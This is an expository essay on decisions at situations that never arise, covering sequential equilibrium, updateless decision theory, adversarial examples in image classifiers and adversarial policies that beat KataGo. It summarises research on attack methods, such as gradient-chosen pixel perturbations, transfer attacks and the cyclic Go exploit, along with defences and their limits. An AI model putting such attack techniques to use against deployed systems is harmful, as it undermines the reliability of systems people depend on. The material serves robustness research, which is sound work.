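The first player should continue if the second player would guess left, and stop if the second player would guess right. The second player's best guess depends on what they would believe after a move that had probability zero, and Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after such a move.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, make such beliefs part of the solution. Every decision must belong to an optimal plan for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs about how play got there. Bonanno, in *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, sets out the further condition that beliefs must be consistent. This means they must be the limit of beliefs calculated by Bayes' rule from plans that give every action a positive probability, as those plans approach the equilibrium.

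In Milchtaich's game, this condition rules out nothing. If the first player goes left by mistake with probability δ and right with probability δ², then

P(left, given that the game continued) = δ / (δ + δ²) = 1 / (1 + δ)

which approaches 1 as δ shrinks. Swapping the two probabilities makes the limit 0. Sequential equilibrium therefore allows the second player to expect either direction, and the choice between these beliefs determines whether the first player stops. Every equilibrium that survives trembling hands is also a sequential equilibrium, as Luo, Qian and Sun, in *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium*, point out, so Selten's stronger standard is at least as strict. But even consistent beliefs can be odd. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that there may be no single conjecture about the opponents'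 plans that would explain them, contrary to what Kreps and Wilson had claimed.

Milchtaich objects that players' beliefs after unexpected moves may be largely arbitrary. He would let a player rule out an action only if some other action does at least as well under every reasonable belief. There may be no equilibrium that meets this standard, so he also allows solutions that leave some responses unspecified. For example, if stopping is worth more than 2 to the first player, the first player stops whatever the second would do, so the solution need not specify the second player's guess. By the same reasoning, a designer can leave a response arbitrary, even when others can read the plan, if no possible response would make anyone want to trigger it.

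Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, raises a different difficulty. Some points can arise only if a player has already behaved irrationally, so it is hard to justify assuming that everyone will be rational from there on. A short game from Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, illustrates the problem:

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
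|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 1 |
| Ann continues and Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
| Both continue and Ann then stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both continue and Ann continues again | 3 | 6 |

Working backwards, Ann would stop at her last move, so Bob would stop before it, so Ann should stop at once. Suppose she continues anyway. Bob should then continue too if he thinks the chance that she will also choose badly at her last move is above one third, because he expects more than the 4 he would get by stopping. If he does, Ann can stop with 4, twice what she would have got by stopping at once, despite her apparent mistake. Like the invoice agent that receives a bill for the exact bank balance, Bob has to decide whether the unexpected move means his model of the other side is wrong.

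Reny's weaker standard requires a player's plan to be optimal only at points that the player's own earlier choices allow. It still rules out the incumbent's threat, because the rival decides whether to enter.

### Betting on what would have happened

These theories depend on what people would believe at points they never reach, which is hard to observe. Siniscalchi gives an example in which Ann can leave, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or stay. If she stays, they each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. Ann gets 3 and Bob 1 if both choose B, Ann gets 1 and Bob 3 if both choose S, and they get nothing if their choices differ. In one equilibrium, Ann leaves because both would choose S if she stayed. An experimenter would like to check that Bob expects Ann to choose S if she stays, but in this equilibrium she never stays.

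The experimenter could offer Bob a bet before Ann moves. In a simple version from Siniscalchi (2020), an earlier draft of *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Bob can take a fixed amount, say 0.9, or bet on S, which pays 1 if Ann chooses S. Neither option pays anything if she leaves. A coin toss decides whether Bob is paid for the game or the bet. Because he is certain that Ann will leave, he is indifferent between the options. Even if he is sure that she would choose S if she stayed, there is a sequential equilibrium in which he takes the 0.9, so the experimenter can't infer his beliefs from his choice.

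Siniscalchi's remedy, structural rationality, replaces the player's beliefs with a series of slightly altered ones. Each gives a positive probability to every point at which the player might have to move, and the series approaches the player's actual beliefs at all of those points. A plan is structurally rational if, for at least one such series, it has the highest expected payoff under every set of beliefs in the series. If Bob gives Ann's staying a probability of δ and thinks she would then choose S with probability r, the two options are worth

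bet on S: δ × r

sure amount: δ × 0.9

Bob should bet on S because r approaches 1. The incumbent in the entry game must likewise give entry a positive probability, so it must plan to accommodate.

Structural rationality is less demanding than the trembling hand, because different series can justify different plans. Siniscalchi calls this "robust caution" in *Foundations of Structural Preferences* (2022), meaning that a player takes implausible events seriously without ranking them in advance. Like the ranked priors of Blume and colleagues, however, this caution only breaks ties. Suppose the short game is changed so that Ann gets 2 instead of 1 if she continues and Bob stops. She then loses nothing by continuing, and structural rationality requires her to continue in case Bob surprises her and lets her reach 4. If she would get 1.99 instead of 2, she should stop at once.

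One could instead occasionally force Ann to stay and watch what happens, but Siniscalchi warns that this can change how people reason. When Ann chooses to stay, she gives up a sure 2, which suggests to Bob that she hopes for 3 and will choose B. Bob can't infer this if somebody forces her to stay. Testers face the same problem when they show an agent an event that would normally be somebody's deliberate choice.

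Some experiments ask participants to state their whole plan in advance, including responses to moves that may never happen. According to Siniscalchi's 2020 draft, people make broadly similar choices whether they plan this way or play move by move, but they play differently when everyone moves at once. Structural rationality can account for both findings. The findings suggest that people think about unexpected moves when they plan, but not that they plan well for very rare ones.

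### Predictors and transparent boxes

A rival can only guess at the incumbent's plan, but decision theorists also consider a predictor that knows an agent's plan almost perfectly. In a version of Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two transparent boxes. The small one holds $1,000 and the large one holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both or only the large one. Before the agent arrives, the predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw the large box full. The predictor fills that box only if the agent would take it and leave the small one.

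Another predictor might instead consider what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, and fill it only if the agent would leave the small box even then. With perfect predictors, the agent's four possible policies earn the following amounts:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Predictor considers a full box | Predictor considers an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
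| Take only the large box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Against the predictor that considers how the agent would respond to an empty box, the best policy includes walking away with nothing if the large box is empty. This response looks absurd, but an agent with this policy never finds the box empty, so it never has to walk away. Like the threat to fight, the response is valuable because it prevents the situation in which the agent would have to carry it out.

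An agent that waits to see the boxes and then picks the better action will always take both, since doing so gets it an extra $1,000. It ends up with $1,000 from either predictor. Waiting costs it money because the predictor reacts to its plan. Under updateless decision theory, the agent should choose the best policy in advance and stick to it.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose it predicts how the agent would respond to a full box and is right 99.9% of the time. An agent that would always take both boxes finds the large one full one time in a thousand and expects $2,000. If it changes only its response to a full box, it expects about $999,000. Under the ε × L bound, that change would be worth no more than about $1,000.

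An agent that learns only from its own experience may never discover that a different response would earn more. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full one never sees a full one, just as an incumbent that would fight any entrant never faces one. The agent therefore never observes what another response to a full box would have earned.

### Replies to situations that never arise

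Some defenders of updateless decision theory conclude that an agent should not assume a situation is real just because it seems to be in it. The agent's policy includes what it would do if it saw a full box, even if it never will. A predictor can examine that planned response, which partly determines which situations are possible. When the agent seems to see a full box, it may be looking at one, or the predictor may be working out what the agent would do.

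The obvious objection is that whatever is happening to an agent must be possible. If the sky turned green, a sensible person would act on that fact. On this view, a response that the agent never carries out has no effect, just as a function that a program never calls returns nothing.

A situation is different from the input that represents it. If an agent would take both boxes, a full box left by a perfect predictor is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. But an image of a full box is an ordinary input, and any program will do something with it, even if it only crashes. Real agents can receive such inputs through deception. For example, the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move, so it would never defect 100 times against an opponent that always cooperated. But somebody could give it a forged record of such a game, and it would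 respond by cooperating.

The objection is harder to answer when the planned response would kill the agent. Suppose an agent must choose between a left-hand box, which is free, and a right-hand box, which costs $100. A predictor has put a bomb in the left-hand box only if it expected the agent to choose the right-hand box on seeing the bomb. The predictor makes one mistake in 10^24 predictions. The agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box. A policy of taking that box anyway almost always saves $100, because an agent with that policy almost never finds a bomb. But this agent has found one, so it would save $100 and die if it followed the policy.

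An agent with this policy that sees the bomb has good reason to doubt the predictor's record. Suppose there was initially one chance in a million that the record was false and the predictor tossed a coin. After the agent sees the bomb, that explanation is about 5 × 10^17 times as likely as a one-in-10^24 mistake. A careful agent would allow for this when choosing its policy. If it values its life at $10 million, it should plan to avoid the bomb whenever it gives the coin-tossing explanation a prior probability above about one in 50,000.

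## Whether image classifiers fail at random or by rule on unnatural inputs

The invoice agent example assumes that nothing in the agent's training or design shaped its response to the fatal string, so the response is arbitrary. Experiments can test whether real learning systems also behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike their training data, and some of the most detailed evidence comes from image classifiers. More training data might remove a classifier's errors on unnatural images if those errors are random. But if they come from something the classifier learned, fixing them one at a time will not help much, because what it learned will keep producing new ones.

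### Pockets that random testing misses

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and used the network's parameters to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every image they tried, in every network, and the changes were hard to see.

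Random changes did far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 made one small network misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. Testing with random noise alone would have made the network look reliable.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling almost never hits. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which are spread densely among the real numbers. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) used this comparison to imagine a classifier meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from a continuous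 range is rational with probability zero, so the classifier's expected score is perfect, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin asked why a neural network would learn such a strange rule.

Szegedy and colleagues' results already suggested that the errors were not random, because two networks trained on different images shared many weaknesses. The researchers split 60,000 training images in half and trained a network on each half. They then altered test images to fool the first network and enlarged the changes to size 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images altered with random noise of the same size.

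In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the networks' linear nature, meaning that the networks respond to small changes largely by adding up their effects. Suppose a network multiplies each of n pixels by a weight of either w or −w and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by e, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the total by n × e × w. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by only √n × e × w. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the chosen change moves the total 28 times as far as a random one typically does.

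The chosen change is one of 2^784, or about 10^236, ways to raise or lower each of the 784 pixels. Random sampling would almost never produce it, but anyone who can read the weights can write it down immediately. A secret string is similarly easy to find if an opponent can confirm it one character at a time. The errors in this example include every image whose total falls on the wrong side of a threshold, so they do not form a small pocket. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), later work rejected small pockets as the explanation in favour of large regions with many dimensions.

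### How much a network confidently calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured such regions directly. For each class, they consider the set of all possible images that a network confidently assigns to it:

set for class c = all images x with P(c, given x) > 0.9

Their main experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, with three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels.

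To sample the set for "cat", they start with random noise and adjust all 3,072 numbers slightly in the direction that most increases the network's probability for "cat". They bring any number that has left the permitted range back to its limit, and repeat until the probability passes 0.9. They do this from many random starting points, then calculate how widely the resulting images vary. If λ is the variance along each of the main directions in which the images differ, then

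effective dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

This estimate of dimension is 1 if the images vary in only one direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in all directions. It was about 3,060 for a standard network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second method, which uses the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

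Most images that this network confidently calls cats look like static to a person. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network accepts exponentially more images as cats than people would.

They also explain why such a large set should lie close to every image. The difference between two random pixel values has a mean square of 1/6, so the average squared distance between two random images is 3,072/6 = 512. Now replace one of the images with a flat set that extends a long way in d directions. Moving along the set can cancel the differences in those directions, which leaves only the others:

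expected squared distance ≈ (3,072 − d) / 6

For a set with d = 20 dimensions, the squared distance is about 509, so the set is almost as far away as another random image. For d = 3,060, it is 2. These figures are somewhat too low for a set of limited size. In a model with set sizes based on the standard network, the squared distance falls from about 500 for sets with few dimensions to about 50 for a set with all 3,072. If the set for every class is this large, every photograph of a dog is close to images that the classifier confidently labels "cat" or "truck".

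Even when a set is close to an image, random changes may rarely move the image into the set, because they mostly move it parallel to the boundary instead of across it. Similarly, most random changes to the pixels in the earlier sum cancel out.

If this explanation is right, networks that resist attacks better should have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a series of strong attacks. Each attack may change any colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower in effective dimension and further from random images, though nobody had trained the networks to have smaller sets.

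Even in the most robust networks, the average effective dimension was about 250, far above the 10 of real photographs. Samples from most classes still looked like noise, as four of the networks show:

| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable samples | Effective dimension of those classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | – |
| 43.21% | None | – |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

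The mismatch is even larger for bigger images. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on images of 150,528 numbers each. The set of images that CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had an effective dimension above 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of meaningless letters gave about the same result as a real one, although no photograph could match the meaningless caption.

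These measurements have two weaknesses as an explanation. Every sample starts as random noise and stops changing as soon as the network is confident. If the set is close to every starting point, the samples will remain almost as varied as the noise, so the high dimension may be partly a result of the closeness it is supposed to explain. The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60–70% confident about photographs they classify correctly. This could explain some of the fall in dimension. The comparison of 18 networks is good evidence that robustness and smaller sets are correlated, but it does not show that one causes the other.

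On this account, a designer has to teach the network what lies between and beyond the training photographs. Salvatore and colleagues point out that adding artificially generated images to the training data makes networks more robust, and suggest this works by bringing the network's sets closer to the real ones. But no collection of examples could cover 3,072 dimensions evenly, since even two values per dimension would require 2^3072 images. The network therefore has to fill the gaps by generalising correctly from the examples it gets.

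### Errors that follow real patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these errors follow from patterns that help the network classify ordinary photographs. They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can calculate from an image x, such as how furry it looks. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

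average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust if it stays useful when an opponent makes the worst permitted change to each image:

average of the lowest y × f(x + change) > 0

Training for accuracy reinforces features that help predict the label, whether or not they are robust. If a cat's ears and a faint texture that people cannot see predict the label equally well, training does not favor the ears over the texture.

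To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that target class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They ran one version with target classes chosen at random and another in which every image from a given class had the same wrong target.

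| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks did much better, so they had learned a lot about real dogs and cats from pictures that seemed to have the wrong labels. The result for fixed targets is especially striking because the visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong labels. A network that relied on those shapes would have done worse than guessing on the ordinary photographs.

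If the changes had exploited accidental flaws in the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful from them. Networks that learn the same faint patterns should share their errors, which would explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered images. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the types that had learned most from those images.

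The network therefore classifies a picture with a dog's shape and a cat's faint texture by a rule it learned from real photographs, not arbitrarily, even though such a picture may never occur in nature. Training rewarded that rule millions of times, although the designer did not intend it and may not know about it.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not fit this explanation. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got similar results, 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. They then made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others of the same design trained the same way from different random starting points. Networks trained on these examples scored 11.3% and 7.8% on ordinary photographs, about the same as guessing.

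Crawford and colleagues call such errors "adversarial bugs". They are specific to one network and fragile. When the experimenters slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the images, the network labelled about 86% of them correctly again. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong labels about 95% of the time.

To estimate how common the bugs are, Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and measured how much the changed image altered the answers of four others. They scored this on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, meaning the other networks' answers hardly changed. The second network had also been trained on adversarial examples.

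| Largest change to a colour value | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

The answer depends on how much the opponent can change the image. Against the standard network, the smallest attacks mostly exploit accidents, while attacks at the usual limit of 8/255 almost always exploit patterns that other networks have learned too. The cutoff of 0.1 is a choice, and Crawford and colleagues think there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of error.

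The two kinds of failure need different repairs. One training method favours networks that keep working when their weights change slightly. It cut bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% of the smallest attacks, but attackers could still manipulate the patterns that networks share with changes to the image no larger than before.

Removing those patterns means changing what the network learns. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on this set produced a more robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network classified 42.2% of images correctly after changes of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard one. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. The new network had apparently learned fragile patterns from the filtered images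 as well.

Salvatore and colleagues reply that fragile patterns cannot be the whole explanation, because robust networks both ignore certain features and confidently assign a smaller set of images to each class. The two findings are compatible. If a faint pattern is enough to make a network confidently classify an image as a cat, then adding that pattern can turn almost any image into a "cat", and the set of "cats" will be enormous.

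### Mistakes on images that could be real

Some adversarial examples look entirely natural. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) studied them with artificial pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program shifted, stretched, resized and rotated the letters at random. The researchers knew exactly how the program made the pictures, so they could tell whether it could have produced a given altered picture.

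When Stutz and colleagues took ordinary adversarial examples and looked for the nearest picture that the program that generated the data could have made, they almost always got the original picture back. The attack had added a pattern that no combination of font, position and rotation could create, so the altered picture had probability zero under that program.

They then attacked the network by changing only the program's own settings, for example by rotating a letter slightly. This also produced errors, but these were much harder to find. For handwritten characters, they had to approximate the process with a learned model, and one such change removed the tail of an 8.

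More training data reduced the natural-looking errors. As Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training pictures from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of attacks that used only valid settings fell along with the network's ordinary error rate. Attacks with unnatural patterns succeeded about as often as before unless the network had also trained on adversarial examples. A designer who collects more ordinary data can therefore expect fewer mistakes on unusual real images, but little protection from an opponent who can change individual pixels.

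Natural-looking adversarial examples are rare but have positive probability, so a large enough sample of ordinary images would eventually include some like them. Unnatural ones may be impossible rather than just rare, with probability zero under the process that generates ordinary images, so no amount of sampling from that process would produce them. The network still responds to them, and according to Ilyas and colleagues, it often does so by rules it learned from ordinary data.

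### Whether any classifier could avoid these errors

A series of theorems suggests that adversarial examples are unavoidable, whatever a network learns. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that contains at least half of the probability. For example, slightly more than half of all sequences of 100 coin tosses contain at least 50 heads, and in about 99.9% of sequences, turning over 15 coins or fewer is enough to reach 50. With 10,000 coins, turning over about 155, or less than 2% of them, is enough to reach 5,000 just as often. If pixels behaved like coins, a tiny change to each one would move almost any image into another class.

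Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review these theorems and test their assumptions. One, by Shafahi and colleagues, applies even to a perfect classifier. It treats each image as a point in a cube that contains every possible image, and assumes that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the image's class. Let U be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. The probability that the classifier either gets an image wrong or fails after a change of length ε is then at least

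1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If the class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.3% of images. In a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length typically shifts each number by less than 2% of its range.

But real photographs occupy only a minute part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of the smallest suitable box around each class in three collections of images. For pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average corresponds to about 10^-1067 of the cube's volume. U must then be at least 10^1067, so the formula gives a huge negative number and guarantees nothing. They had to add many rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies to make the estimate possible, but even a very large error in it would not change this result.

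Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, but this condition is very hard to check for real photographs. The changes that fool neural networks generally do not fool people, which is a reason for optimism that robust image classifiers can exist.

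In practice, higher resolution still helped the attackers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For one adversarially trained network, the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of seed pictures was 30 times smaller at the highest resolution than at the lowest. The largest pictures have 39 times as many colour values as the smallest, so the total squared change was about the same or slightly larger, but it was spread more thinly, which makes it harder for a person to see. Forcing a particular wrong label required only a little more change than causing any error, and the difference shrank as resolution rose.

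Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) provides evidence that design matters. Daniely and Mehalel study untrained convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, with random weights. They prove that, for any fixed image with values in a standard range, one step in the direction that most changes the output has at least a 95% chance of reversing the network's decision. For typical images with d numbers, the step's length is 1/√d times the image's length, up to a constant factor, which is essentially as small as possible.

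Learned patterns cannot explain this, because an untrained network has not learned any. The theorem assumes two classes and a fixed number of layers that do not widen much. It also assumes smooth responses inside the network, which excludes one very common design. It does not establish whether training could remove the weakness. An untrained network's answers are arbitrary on every image, so reversing an answer with a small change to the image is less remarkable than fooling a network that recognises real cats.

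If some version of the impossibility theorems applied to real photographs, a designer would have to accept that opponents can find errors, and would have to limit the damage. The existing theorems do not establish that such errors are unavoidable on real photographs, and the results on untrained networks describe only the state before training.

### The price of robustness

Adversarially trained networks still misclassify many attacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of these networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every network with the same set of strong attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, but only 75.28% when attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The attacks succeed on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. The 30 ImageNet networks average 73.12%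 on ordinary images and 46.69% under attack, even though the attacks can change each value only half as much. All the scores under attack are upper limits, because a better attack might find more errors.

The best CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training scores 99.5% on ordinary images, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust one. Differences in design explain some of this gap. But when Bunzel compared robust and standard networks of identical design, the robust ones still scored about 8 points lower on average.

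This gap exposes a weakness in applying the ε × L argument to neural networks, because the argument depends on a repair changing nothing until the rare event happens. A programmer can repair the invoice agent that way by deleting one instruction. But a neural network uses the same weights for every image, so training that changes its response to altered images also changes its response to ordinary ones, and the repair worsens everyday performance even if no opponent ever appears.

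Suppose an opponent alters a fraction q of the images and the 99.5% network fails on all of them, as the standard CIFAR-10 network did in Salvatore and colleagues' tests. If every error is equally harmful, the most robust network is the better choice only when q is above about 7%. If an error that an opponent causes is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or one image in 1,300.

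Stutz and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness do not have to conflict. On their artificial letters, adversarial training matched the accuracy of ordinary training when it used 1.5 to 2 times as many images. It is less clear whether this holds for photographs, since even the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard still loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

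## Whether stronger agents still fail on inputs chosen by opponents

Image classifiers make errors on altered photographs, but they are only roughly as good as people at their task, so more capable systems might outgrow this weakness. Go is a better test because the best Go programs have been far stronger than any human player for years. A strong Go program also seems like it should be hard to fool. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out that an opponent can influence the program only by making legal moves, and that Go is a contest by nature. They also see no fundamental conflict in Go between ordinary strength and robustness.

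### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses it to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

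In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attack was grey-box because the program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access its weights.

The first opponent the researchers trained exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. Under the computer rules that KataGo uses, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, so the opponent passed too and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while that could still affect the result. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version, which was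 about as strong as before in ordinary play.

This narrow repair, the kind that would fix the invoice agent, did not make KataGo safe. Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired version and got an opponent with a different strategy. The opponent places a small group of stones, lures KataGo into surrounding the group with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often predicts the loss of the ring only one move before the capture.

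This "cyclic" attack also works against KataGo without the repair, and searching harder reduces its success only slowly:

| KataGo's search per move | Opponent's wins | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

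The opponent beats a Go program that beats professionals, but it loses to most amateurs. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 online games against the public it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

People can also use the strategy themselves. A Go expert on the team studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. Finding the flaw had taken over 2,000 days of graphics processor (GPU) time, but once the games were public, everyone else could find it with almost no difficulty.

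### Why self-play did not correct the flaw

An idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, and in a game like Go no opponent can exploit a player who follows one. But real training improves a program's play only in the kinds of position that come up, and rings are rare when KataGo plays itself. Both sides have the same blind spot, so neither has learned to aim for a ring. The pricing software in the entry game has the same problem.

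In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, KataGo's developer explains that fights between groups racing to capture each other take an enormous number of forms, and that self-play explores the ordinary ones reasonably well. But what KataGo learns from them does not carry over well enough to rings, which also take a vast number of forms. A ring can be large or small, loose or solid, and may contain another ring.

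KataGo's response to a ring is therefore not fully arbitrary. The network appears to judge whether stones are safe by a method that works on ordinary groups but fails on groups that form rings. Many image classifier errors similarly come from patterns learned from ordinary photographs. Under the ε × L bound, misjudging rings barely reduced KataGo's expected performance in self-play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either flaw before them.

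KataGo also reconsiders its plan at every move, as a supporter of the third position would want, which helped but did not prevent these losses. Wang and colleagues returned to KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it had lost using 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But an opponent that had trained against deeper search set traps further ahead, making its captures an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version. In five games that KataGo had lost using a million visits, it still chose a losing move at the critical point when given a billion.

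One reason is that the search relies on the network to decide which continuations to explore, so a mistake in the network also misdirects the search. Surprising moves would not have been much of a warning either. In one game the researchers analysed, the opponent played so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The obvious explanation for such moves is that the opponent is weak, and in this case that was correct.

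### Defences that stopped only the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions containing rings of stones. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new version. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

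Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They had to train this program from scratch, and it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

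| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
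| Transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The attacker's share of compute includes the training of any earlier attacker it was built from. This explains the last figure, because the transformer program was small and its attacker was built from the original attacker. The attacker's extra training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program.

After the nine rounds, the program usually beat every attacker it had trained against, but it could still lose to a new one. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the program's compute won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder. The defence also made the program weaker, although the rules of Go don't require that trade-off. The 2022 version of KataGo, from which the researchers had started, beat the hardened program in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

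Tseng and colleagues found one attack that did not use rings. It makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo's developer says that the exact form of the repetition rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and that similar shapes are usually harmless. Changing the rule does not change the network's predictions for these positions, so the network has apparently learned to ignore the rule there.

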